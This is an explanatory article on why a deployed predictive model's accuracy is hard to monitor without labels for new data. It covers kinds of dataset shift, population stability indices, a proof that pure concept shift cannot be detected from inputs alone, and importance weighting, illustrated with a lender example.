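# Why a deployed model's performance is hard to monitor without labels for new data

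## The monitoring problem: what is known after deployment and what is missing

Model monitoring means checking whether a predictive model still works after deployment. Before deployment, the check is simple. The developers collect cases with known answers, train the model on some of them, and count how often it gets the rest right. After deployment, the model receives new cases, and for many of those the correct answer comes late or not at all. For example, a bank that uses a model to score a loan application has to wait a year or more to learn whether the applicant repays, and it never finds out if it refuses the loan.

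*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes supervised monitoring, which compares predictions with observed outcomes, from unsupervised monitoring, which runs earlier, on new inputs and the model's predictions for them. A label-free monitor is any procedure that evaluates a deployed model using labelled data collected before deployment and unlabelled inputs that arrive afterwards.

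### What the monitor has to work with

$X$ denotes the input (for example, an applicant's income) and $Y$ denotes the correct answer, or label (default or repayment). The deployed model is a classifier $f$, a fixed rule that gives each input $x$ a predicted label $f(x)$. The source data are the labelled cases from before deployment, on which the developers trained and tested $f$, and they follow a joint distribution $P_S(X,Y)$. The target data are the cases $f$ is applied to after deployment, and they follow a joint distribution $P_T(X,Y)$. The monitor has the inputs for the target data but not the labels. If the two distributions were the same, the accuracy measured in testing would also hold after deployment, apart from sampling error.

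The unknown quantity is the accuracy on target data:

$$A_T = \sum_x P_T(x)\, P_T(Y = f(x) \mid x)$$

The model's accuracy on the target data is the sum, over all kinds of input, of each kind's share of the data times the probability that the model is right about it. (With continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral.) The monitor can estimate the shares $P_T(x)$ by counting, and the estimate improves as more inputs arrive. Estimating the probabilities $P_T(Y = f(x) \mid x)$ requires target labels, which are unavailable. The corresponding source probabilities, $P_S(Y = f(x) \mid x)$, can be estimated from the source data and used as a substitute, but the monitor cannot determine from the target inputs whether the two sets of probabilities agree.

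Suppose a lender gave loans to every applicant during a trial period, so that the source labels are complete. In the source data, 40% of applicants have low incomes and 60% have high incomes. Of the low-income applicants, 60% default, compared with 10% of the high-income applicants. The model predicts default for every low-income applicant and repayment for every high-income applicant.

| Per 100 source applicants | Default | Repay | Correct predictions |
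|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (40) | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| High income (60) | 6 | 54 | 54 |

Source accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 78%. After deployment, the lender can count new applicants by income and will quickly notice if the low-income share moves away from 40%. It cannot tell from those counts whether 60% of low-income applicants still default.

### Kinds of shift

Any difference between $P_S(X,Y)$ and $P_T(X,Y)$ is a dataset shift, in the definition that *Shift Happens* (2021) gives. To sort shifts into kinds, statisticians split the joint distribution into two factors, which they can do in two ways:

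$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Each kind of shift is then a statement about which factor changes and which stays.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the lender example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | More low-income applicants, same default rate within each income group |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Nothing in particular | Low-income applicants default at a new rate |
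| Pure concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | A new default rate, while the income mix stays at 40 to 60 |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | More defaulters, with the same income mix among defaulters and among repayers as before |

Label shift is defined using the other factorisation, but it usually changes both parts of the first one. In the lender's source data, 30% of applicants default, and 80% of those defaulters have low incomes. If label shift raised the share of defaulters to 50%, low-income applicants would make up about 51% of all applicants and default at a rate of about 78%.

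Real cases often mix the types of shift that the table separates. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift: as pay rises across the economy, a model that rates people by income slowly fails. But a given income also buys less after years of wage growth, so it may well carry a different risk of default than before, which would be concept shift. The paper's example of concept shift, a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, could just as easily change who applies.

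The kind of shift also does not determine whether it is harmful. A shift is harmful if it lowers the deployed model's performance and benign if it does not. If the low-income share rises from 40% to 60% and default rates within each income group stay the same, the lender's accuracy falls to 72%, because the model is less accurate for low-income applicants. If the share instead drops to 20%, accuracy rises to 84%. Both are covariate shifts of 20 percentage points. Concept shift can also either lower or raise accuracy. For example, if low-income applicants begin to default at a rate of 80%, accuracy rises to 86%, because the model predicts default for all of them and is now right more often.

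Papers in this field define the same terms differently, so readers need to check the definitions in each one. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, including plain covariate shift. It also says that a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ fixed lowers accuracy, which the 86% case contradicts. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes another convention, in which a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is "real drift" and a change in $P(X)$ is "virtual drift" or "data drift", and notes that some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes of any sort. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift", according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). A claim to detect concept drift without labels may therefore mean only that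 a method detects a change in the inputs.

### Three different tasks

People ask a monitor for at least three things, and a method that does one of them well can be useless for another.

Detecting a change in the inputs is the easiest task. The monitor uses a two-sample test, which compares a sample of source inputs with a sample of target inputs to test the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. For a single numerical feature, for instance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the fraction of each sample that lies below each value and reports the largest gap between the two fractions. A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the distributions are the same, and its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when they differ. Lowering the alarm threshold increases both. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day on a stable population,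 produces about 18 false alarms a year.

Detecting a fall in performance is a separate task from detecting a change in the inputs. Its null hypothesis is that $A_T$ is no lower than source accuracy (or some tolerated level), so a false alarm means something different. When the lender's low-income share drops to 20%, an alarm from a two-sample test is correct about the inputs, which did change, but it is a false alarm for someone monitoring for harm, because the model's accuracy rose.

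The third task is to estimate $A_T$ itself. An accurate estimate shows whether performance fell and, unlike an alarm, by how much. Researchers usually measure success by the absolute gap between estimated and true accuracy, which they can compute only on test data whose labels they have held back.

Banks mostly do the first task while they wait for the data that would let them do the others. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the routine for credit scorecards, the models that turn an applicant's attributes into a probability of default. Suppose a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5% over 12 months. After 12 months it can compare the number of defaults with the expected five. If the number is far off, either customers with given attributes have become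 more or less risky (concept shift) or the mix of attributes has changed (covariate shift). Before the 12 months are up the bank can test only for a changed mix, and it commonly does so with the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts customers into groups, writes $q_j$ for the share of group $j$ when it built the scorecard and $p_j$ for the share now, and computes

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

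The index is zero when the shares agree and grows as they diverge. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a PSI above 0.2 as the common industry rule for declaring drift. For the lender, the shift to 60% low-income applicants lowers accuracy by six points and has a PSI of 0.16. The shift to 20% raises accuracy by six points and has a PSI of 0.196. The rule therefore flags neither shift, and the index is higher for the one that improves accuracy.

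Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm. Banks have very large samples, so a test detects differences far too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that this casts doubt on p-values, and that rules of thumb are also doubtful because they lack statistical justification. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov result was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful.

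du Pisanie and colleagues also describe a case that shows how much an input test leaves open. A scorecard treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the past two months as high risk. A new credit provider enters the market and runs an enquiry on the whole population for marketing purposes. Everybody's count goes up by one, and the test registers a large change in the inputs. They call this instability of measurement and set it apart from a real change of population. In the terms used above, though, the link between input and label has moved as well, since a customer with three recorded enquiries now carries the risk that used to go with two. The PSI has the same value whether the customers changed or only the meaning of the count did, and someone has to go and find out which.

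### Why the labels are missing

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, put the reasons for missing labels into one formula. Let case $k$ arrive at time $k$. Its label is available at time $t$ if

$$\mathcal{O}_k(t) = \mathbb{I}[k + \Delta_k \le t] \cdot A_k$$

equals 1. Here $\Delta_k$ is the delay before the label arrives, the indicator $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $A_k$ is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label for the case and 0 if nobody does.

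The most familiar obstacle is the delay before labels arrive. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender waits for the loan to mature. The paper states these ranges without measurements to support them, and measured delays for fraud look much shorter. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) examined a real detection system and found that 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. The two sets of figures probably describe different events. Blocking a card confirms a fraud, but an undisputed transaction is confirmed as genuine only after the dispute period ends. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026)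 reports that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate fraud models, and mentions delays of months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for clinical outcomes.

If the delay in receiving labels does not depend on the label or the model, accuracy computed from the labels received so far is only out of date. It becomes biased when one class gets its labels sooner. In fraud detection, for example, frauds are confirmed in days and non-frauds in months, so early labels over-represent fraud. Prati and de Faria point out that any correction fitted to those labels has the same bias.

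Labels are also missing because they are expensive to produce. Somebody has to investigate a suspicious payment or read a scan, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the verification delay to investigators' limited time. An organisation that can afford to label only a fraction of cases can still get an unbiased estimate of accuracy by picking those cases at random, though the estimate will rest on a smaller sample.

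Measured accuracy can be misleading when the model's own decisions determine which cases get labels. This happens in lending, because lenders observe repayment only from people to whom they lent. Suppose the lender in the example follows its model and refuses every low-income applicant. It then collects outcomes only from high-income applicants, on whom the model is right 90% of the time, so measured accuracy is 90% while true accuracy is 78%. If the low-income share rises to 60%, true accuracy drops to 72%, but measured accuracy stays at 90%. Waiting for more outcomes does not correct the error. Mougan Navarro notes that the standard remedy, granting loans to a randomly chosen group whatever the model predicts, has financial and social costs.

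Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a hospital treats a patient whom its model has flagged as likely to deteriorate, and the patient recovers, the record shows a wrong prediction even though the prediction may have been right. The formula from Prati and de Faria has no term for this, because the label does arrive. But the label records what happened after treatment, whereas the model was built to predict what would happen without it.

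Without labels, organisations mostly monitor a model's inputs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring deployed systems, 37 of them academic and 57 from grey literature, chiefly tool websites and preprints. Fifteen sources report difficulty with labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action", and eight offer a way to deal with this, usually a substitute measure. Changes in the distribution of inputs and of predictions are among the properties monitored most often. Only two sources monitor concept drift, which Naveed and colleagues define as a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They warn that inputs can change without performance getting worse, and that stable inputs do not guarantee a correct model.

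There is little evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. These counts describe practice, because the review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had a record of real deployment. It excludes research papers that test label-free methods only on benchmark datasets, and most methods that try to estimate accuracy or detect harm come from such papers.

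## Why inputs alone cannot reveal a changed link between inputs and labels

If the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same, no monitor can detect the change without labels, however much new data it uses. A short proof shows that this holds for any model and any statistical test.

### The argument step by step

Let $D_S$ stand for the labelled source data, $X_1, \dots, X_m$ for the target inputs, and $U$ for any random numbers the monitor draws, for instance to pick a subsample. Whatever the monitor outputs, whether an alarm, a drift score or an accuracy estimate, it computes by some rule $g$:

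$$M = g(D_S, X_1, \dots, X_m, U)$$

1. By definition, no target label appears in the formula.
2. The developers collected $D_S$ before deployment, so nothing that happens afterwards alters it.
3. Under pure concept shift, $P_T(X) = P_S(X)$. The target inputs have exactly the distribution they would have had if nothing had changed.
4. Everything that goes into $g$ therefore has the same joint distribution with the shift as without it, and so does the output $M$.
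5. An alarm is one possible output, so it is equally probable in both cases:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{pure concept shift}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shift})$$

The left side is the monitor's power and the right side is its false-alarm rate. They are equal for any number of target inputs, $m$. In ordinary testing, a larger sample helps because it makes a real difference between two distributions easier to distinguish from sampling noise. Here the two distributions are the same, so even knowing $P_T(X)$ exactly would not help. Lowering the alarm threshold does not help either, because it raises power and the false-alarm rate by the same amount. The daily test that produces about 18 false alarms a year would still produce about 18 alarms a year after a pure concept shift.

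A pure concept shift changes the link between inputs and labels but not the distribution of inputs, so an alarm from an input monitor, or the lack of one, is no evidence about whether such a shift has happened. If a lender thinks there is a 10% chance of a pure concept shift and a 90% chance that nothing has changed, it should still put the chance of a shift at 10% after a year of monitoring inputs, whatever the results.

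If a monitor uses the order in which inputs arrive, step 3 requires the whole sequence of inputs to have the same distribution as before, not just each input on its own. If the same kinds of applicant began to arrive in clusters, a monitor could detect the clustering, but that is a change in the inputs.

The lender example from the previous section shows how much damage can go unnoticed. Suppose the government expands a scheme that helps low-income borrowers with repayments, and the default rate among low-income applicants falls from 60% to 20%. Recorded incomes and the default rate among high-income applicants stay the same.

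| Per 100 target applicants | Default | Repay | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (40) | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| High income (60) | 6 | 54 | 54 |

Accuracy falls from 78% to 62% because the model still predicts default for all 40 low-income applicants and is now wrong about 32 of them. The low-income share is still 40%, and the model still predicts default for 40% of applicants, so the population stability index (PSI) is zero.

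The monitor outputs the same number for a batch of 100 applications whether they have the old outcomes or the new ones, because the outcomes are not part of its input.

### From detecting a fall to estimating accuracy

An accuracy estimate is also an output $M$, so the same argument applies to it. A label-free method's estimate $e$ has the same distribution whether the lender's true accuracy is 78% or 62%. The distances from $e$ to 78 and from $e$ to 62 add up to at least 16 points, so the method's average error is at least 8 points in at least one of the two situations.

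The true range of possibilities is much wider than those two values. Let $a$ be the probability that the model is right about a low-income target applicant and $b$ the same for a high-income one. Then

$$A_T = 0.4\,a + 0.6\,b$$

and the inputs place no restriction on $a$ or $b$. If every applicant does what the model predicts, accuracy is 100%. If every applicant does the opposite, it is 0%. Anything in between is possible too. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee available comes from always answering 50%, which is never wrong by more than 50 points.

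Assuming a limit on how far the link can move narrows the range. If the lender assumes that neither $a$ nor $b$ has moved by more than 10 points from its source value, accuracy must lie between 68% and 88%. But the lender cannot get the 10-point limit from the target inputs.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, suppose that $P_S(X,Y)$ and $P_T(X)$ are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. Their Proposition 1 states that, for arbitrary classifiers, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible $P_T(Y \mid X)$.

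One direction is immediate: given $P_T(X)$ and $P_T(Y \mid X)$, anyone can compute the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates for $P_T(Y \mid X)$ remain possible, $p$ and $p'$, and that the labels are 0 and 1. The proof builds a classifier whose accuracy differs between them:

- Where $p$ gives label 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, the classifier predicts 0.
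- Where $p$ gives label 1 a lower probability, it predicts 1.
- Where the two agree, it can predict anything.

Wherever the candidates differ, this classifier is wrong more often under $p$ than under $p'$. Its two error rates therefore differ by

$$\text{err}_p - \text{err}_{p'} = \sum_x P_T(x)\,\bigl|\,p(1 \mid x) - p'(1 \mid x)\,\bigr|$$

which is greater than zero if the candidates differ on any input that occurs in the target data. Since both candidates fit everything that is known, nothing can determine which error rate is the true one.

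In the lender's case, let $p$ be the old default rates and $p'$ the new ones. The construction gives a classifier that predicts repayment for low-income applicants. It misclassifies 60% of them under the old rates and 20% under the new ones, so its overall error differs by 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points.

Estimating the accuracy of one particular model requires less information than estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers. Suppose the default rate falls from 60% to 45% among low-income applicants and from 10% to zero among high-income ones. The lender's model then gets 18 of the 40 low-income applicants and all 60 of the high-income ones right, so its accuracy is still 78%, even though $P_T(Y \mid X)$ has changed for every applicant. An assumption can therefore determine $A_T$ without determining $P_T(Y \mid X)$. For example, if the model's confidences are calibrated on the target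 data, its accuracy equals its average confidence. Calibration constrains only the average accuracy within each group of cases that share a confidence, not $P_T(Y \mid X)$ for each case. But it is still an assumption about target labels, and the target inputs cannot confirm it.

Accuracy can be harder to identify than the optimal predictor, although Garg and colleagues summarise their result by calling it "just as hard". We could know the optimal predictor without knowing how often it is right. For example, the best prediction for low-income applicants is default whether 60% or 80% of them default, but the lender's accuracy is 78% in the first case and 86% in the second.

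Accuracy is still identifiable under assumptions that determine $P_T(Y \mid X)$, most commonly the assumption that it equals $P_S(Y \mid X)$. But Garg and colleagues point out in a corollary that no estimator can be right under every kind of shift, because different assumptions can fit the same data and imply different accuracies.

### More signals computed from the inputs

Modern monitors use far more than raw inputs, and it is natural to hope that a richer signal would pick up what a count of incomes misses. Solozobov gives the short answer. Any label-free statistic is a function $T(X)$ of the input, and if the distribution of $X$ stays the same, so does the distribution of $T(X)$. This covers the usual candidates:

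- **Predictions.** The deployed model is a fixed rule, so the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of predictions.
- **Confidence and entropy.** The model computes these from the input as well. A model that was 90% confident about a certain kind of applicant stays 90% confident when such applicants begin to behave differently.
- **Uncertainty from refitted models.** Mougan Navarro refits a model on many random resamples of the source data and takes the spread of the resulting predictions at $x$ as the uncertainty. The spread depends on the source data and on $x$.
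- **Monitors that learn.** Some methods train a further model on the target inputs, using the deployed model's own predictions in place of labels. The training is one more computation on source data and target inputs, so it is part of $g$.

A score that combines several of these is still a function of the same inputs. The argument does not apply to signals that depend on outcomes, such as early missed payments, because they carry some information about the labels.

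Derived statistics can still sometimes detect changes in the inputs that simpler tests miss. In one of Mougan Navarro's experiments, two features each follow a standard normal distribution in both the source and the target data, but the correlation between them rises from 0 in the source to 0.2 in the target. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate features detect no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the model's feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction, gives p-values below $10^{-147}$.

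The joint distribution of the inputs had changed, but the tests on single features could not detect it. Someone who ran those tests and the test on attributions might wrongly conclude that the inputs were stable and that the attributions had picked up a concept shift.

### Disagreement between models

Solozobov explains why no function of the inputs can detect pure concept shift, then proposes using disagreement between models to cover the gap. The paper lists "concept drift visible to ensemble" as the kind of change that disagreement detects. It also suggests that if disagreement rises while the feature monitors raise no alerts, concept shift or adversarial manipulation becomes the more likely explanation.

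The proposal conflicts with the paper's own argument. For two fixed models $f$ and $h$, the disagreement rate on the target data is

$$\sum_x P_T(x)\,\mathbb{I}[f(x) \neq h(x)]$$

and no label appears in it. If $P(X)$ is unchanged, the disagreement rate is unchanged too.

Suppose the lender runs a second model that predicts repayment for everybody. The two models disagree only about low-income applicants, who make up 40% of the total. In the source data, the first model is right about 78% of all applicants and the second about 70%. After the default rate among low-income applicants falls to 20%, the first is right about 62% and the second about 86%. The second model is now more accurate than the first, but the disagreement rate is still 40%.

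Solozobov notes that disagreement between models fails to reveal a problem when "all models degrade identically". In the example, disagreement also stayed the same when one model got worse and the other got better.

Disagreement between models can rise while feature monitors detect nothing, but for reasons other than a changed link between inputs and labels. The correlation between features may have changed, as in the experiment above. Someone may have altered one of the models, which may be what Solozobov means by suggesting that disagreement could expose a manipulated decision surface. Or the operators may have retrained one of the models on recent outcomes, in which case the monitor is no longer label-free. Solozobov acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the disagreement signal at scale for adversarial attacks. The paper's experiments leave disagreement out because the public datasets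 do not come with several deployed models.

### Feature attributions and the second model

In a worked example in Mougan Navarro's thesis, feature attributions reveal a pure concept shift, which can look like a counterexample. The attributions are Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

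Two independent features $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, before and after deployment. Only the roles of the features change:

$$Y_{\text{old}} = c + \alpha X_1 + \beta X_2 + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{new}} = c + \beta X_1 + \alpha X_2 + \varepsilon$$

The outcome here is a number rather than a class, but the logic is the same. A model $f$ fitted to the old outcomes gives the first feature an attribution of $\alpha(x_1 - \mu)$, and a model $h$ fitted to the new outcomes gives it $\beta(x_1 - \mu)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ in size, the two sets of attributions have different distributions, and a test will detect the difference.

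But fitting $h$ requires the new outcomes. The deployed model is $f$, and its attributions on the new inputs are still $\alpha(x_1 - \mu)$ and $\beta(x_2 - \mu)$, with the same distribution as before. A monitor that tracked only these attributions would therefore miss the increase of $2(\alpha - \beta)^2\sigma^2$ in the model's expected squared error.

Mougan Navarro repeats the exercise with a non-linear relationship, changing the outcome from $X_1^2 X_2$ to $X_1 X_2^2$ plus noise. In samples of 50,000, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests find no difference in the inputs, the outcomes or the two models' predictions. Only the attributions differ, again only because the second model was trained on new labels. Mougan Navarro presents the example as a negative result about unlabelled data, but adds that attributions may still help once labels arrive. By then anyone can measure the model's error directly,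 but the attributions can also indicate which features have changed their role.

In both versions, the overall distribution of outcomes is the same before and after the shift, so knowing the overall rate of each outcome would not have revealed the shift either. The lender could face the same problem if a credit bureau reported that 30% of target applicants default, exactly as in the source data. That figure is consistent with the old default rates of 60% among low-income applicants and 10% among high-income ones, but it is also consistent with rates of 45% and 20%, which would lower the model's accuracy from 78% to 66%.

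### When the inputs change as well

The argument also holds when the inputs change, as they usually do in real populations. Steps 1 to 4 show that the distribution of a monitor's output depends only on the source data and on $P_T(X)$. For any given change in the inputs, that distribution is therefore the same whether or not the link between inputs and labels has also changed.

In the earlier lender example, the share of low-income applicants rises to 60%, which lowers accuracy to 72% if default rates within each income group stay the same. If the default rate among low-income applicants also falls to 20%, accuracy is 48%, and if it rises to 80%, accuracy is 84%. Every input statistic is the same in all three cases.

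*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposes a two-sample test on a model's predictions and remarks that the test can "sometimes" detect concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and labels. This is consistent with the argument here, because the test detects a shift only when the distribution of predictions changes, and for a fixed model that requires the distribution of inputs to change. The test is then responding to the change in inputs, and would have responded the same way if the link between inputs and labels had stayed the same.

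A change in the inputs can still be a reasonable warning sign if past experience shows that such changes tend to accompany changes in the link between inputs and labels. A bank might know from earlier recessions that a sudden change in who applies for loans tends to precede a change in how often similar applicants repay. The warning then depends on labelled data from those recessions, and it is reliable only to the extent that the present resembles them.

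Another option is to record more inputs, because whether a change counts as a concept shift depends on what $X$ contains. Suppose the support scheme used to cover one in six low-income borrowers and now covers five in six. Borrowers in the scheme default at a rate of 10% and other low-income borrowers at 70%, and neither rate has changed. The wider coverage alone lowers the default rate among all low-income borrowers from 60% to 20%.

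A lender that records only income cannot see this change, which is a pure concept shift given its inputs. If the lender also records scheme membership, the same change is a covariate shift. The lender sees the membership count jump and gets the right accuracy, 62%, by applying the old default rates to the new counts. The no-detection argument then applies to the enlarged set of inputs, because the membership count doesn't show whether scheme members still default at 10%. If the scheme had been new, with no members in the source data, the lender would have noticed an unfamiliar kind of applicant but would have had no default rate to apply.

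### Two demonstrations

Two recent experiments changed the labels in a dataset, left the inputs unchanged and ran monitors on the modified dataset. They illustrate the argument but do not test it, because the conclusion follows whenever the premises hold. A different result would have meant there was a mistake in the code or the design.

Solozobov used 1,370,742 loans made from 2008 to 2018 through Lending Club, an American lending platform. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans served as the deployed model, and each of the ten later years was a monitoring window. Four monitors compared each year with 2008: the population stability index (PSI) of the model's scores, the PSI of the features, the entropy of the predictions, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic on the model's confidence. Solozobov then flipped the labels recording whether a loan had defaulted, starting with 3% of loans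 in 2009 and reaching 25% from 2013 onwards. Two further scenarios added random noise to three features, one with the original labels and the other with up to 20% of labels flipped. The results for 2013 are typical.

| Loans from 2013 | Labels flipped | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Labels altered only | 25% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
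| Noise in features | None | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, labels altered | 20% | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |

Flipping the labels left every monitor's output exactly the same in all ten years, because the monitors ran the same calculation on the same loans both times. Solozobov therefore calls the result a structural verification, which shows that no labels had leaked into the monitoring software. A companion study of 590,540 online payments gave the same result.

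The paper does not report the model's accuracy, so it does not show how much harm went undetected. Flipping 25% of the labels at random would lower a model's accuracy from 78% to 64%.

The table also illustrates the more general result. Borrowers had changed a good deal since 2008, and by 2013 the monitoring system already rated the unaltered data "critical", its highest severity rating. It gave the same rating after a quarter of the labels had flipped. An operator would have known that the population was different but could not have told whether the labels had flipped too.

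The other demonstration comes from Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*. They built a label-free detector of harmful shift for TabPFN, a pretrained model that classifies rows of a table by reference to a set of labelled examples. To simulate a concept shift, they permuted the classes in the evaluation data, so that every case of one class received the label of another, and left the inputs untouched. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen shifted batch a more alarming score than a randomly chosen unshifted one. A value of 0.5 is chance. The full test covered ten datasets, with two random seeds each, and these four show the range of results:

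| Dataset | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, classes permuted | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.56 | 98.2 |
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.51 | 64.9 |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.87 | 52.2 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 0.79 | 87.2 |

Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 points across the ten datasets, but on nine of them the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift baseline. That baseline is the right comparison, rather than 0.5, because some baselines were already above chance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high baseline for UCI Heart to a quirk in how they split the data.

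Covertype is the exception. The detector reacted there, so the inputs must have changed, and Nguyen and colleagues found that they had. The procedure drew evaluation cases class by class, so changing the labels produced a slightly different set of cases.

The same experiment included the opposite kind of shift, in which the researchers changed the class proportions but kept the inputs within each class the same. These shifts hardly affected accuracy, yet the detector picked them up with an AUROC of 0.92 or more on seven of the ten datasets. It did no better than its baseline at detecting the shifts that severely reduced accuracy.

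Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to a lemma about where lost accuracy comes from. Let $r(x,y) = P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y)$ be the factor by which a combination of input and label has become more common, and let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 if the model is wrong about that combination and 0 if it is right. Then

$$A_S - A_T = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[(r(X,Y) - 1)\,\ell(X,Y)\bigr]$$

where $A_S$ is source accuracy and $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over the source distribution. The fall in accuracy equals the extra probability that the target data place on the model's mistakes. For the lender, low-income applicants who repay are one kind of mistake, and their share doubles from 16% to 32%. The other kind, high-income applicants who default, stays at 6%. The formula gives (2 − 1) × 0.16, which is the 16 points lost.

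The lemma is correct, but by itself it does not show that a loss is undetectable, since it describes visible and invisible losses alike. The missing step is to split the factor in two:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} \times \frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid x)}$$

A monitor can estimate the ratio of target to source input densities from the inputs alone. Under pure concept shift, that ratio is 1 everywhere, and the entire drop in performance comes from the change in the probability of each label given the input. Estimating that change requires labels from the target data.

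## Estimating accuracy when the link is assumed fixed

If the lender assumes that the default rate within each kind of applicant has not changed, so that $P_T(Y \mid X) = P_S(Y \mid X)$, the only new information it needs to estimate the model's accuracy is the current mix of applicants. The source data show how often the model is right about each kind of applicant, and the target inputs show how many of each kind there now are.

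### Reweighting the source data

The calculation starts from the definition of target accuracy:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_T &= \sum_x P_T(x)\,P_T(Y=f(x)\mid x) \\
&= \sum_x P_T(x)\,P_S(Y=f(x)\mid x) \\
&= \sum_x P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,P_S(Y=f(x)\mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbb{I}[f(X)=Y]\bigr], \qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces target probabilities with source ones, which is valid if the link between inputs and labels is unchanged. The third line multiplies and divides by $P_S(x)$, which works only if $P_S(x)$ is above zero for every input that occurs in the target data. The result is an average over labelled source cases, with each case with input $x$ weighted by $w(x)$. Target error likewise equals source error calculated with the same weights. Statisticians call the method importance weighting, and *Handling covariate shift by model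 averaging* (2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Suppose the share of low-income applicants rises from 40% in the source data to 70% in the new data. Each low-income source applicant then gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each high-income one gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

| Per 100 source applicants | Correct predictions | Weight | Weighted correct | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
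| Low income (40) | 24 | 1.75 | 42 | 28 |
| High income (60) | 54 | 0.5 | 27 | 3 |

The estimated accuracy is 69%, down from 78%. The lender should use only source cases held out of training, since a model usually does better on the cases it was trained on.

With dozens of features, there are too many kinds of applicant to count. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which needs no default labels. If $h(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that an input $x$ comes from the target sample, then

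$$w(x) \approx \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 applicants in each, there are 400 low-income applicants in the source sample and 700 in the target sample, so $h$ is 700/1,100 for low incomes and the formula gives 1.75 again.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a hospital wants to use a model developed on another hospital's patients. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, list the same two conditions under other names. "Positivity" is the support condition, that every kind of input in the target data also occurs in the source data. "Conditional transportability" is the condition that the link is unchanged. The analyst can in principle test positivity because it concerns only inputs, though this is hard with many variables. Inputs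 alone can't be used to test conditional transportability, which Steingrimsson and colleagues call uncertain and sometimes controversial.

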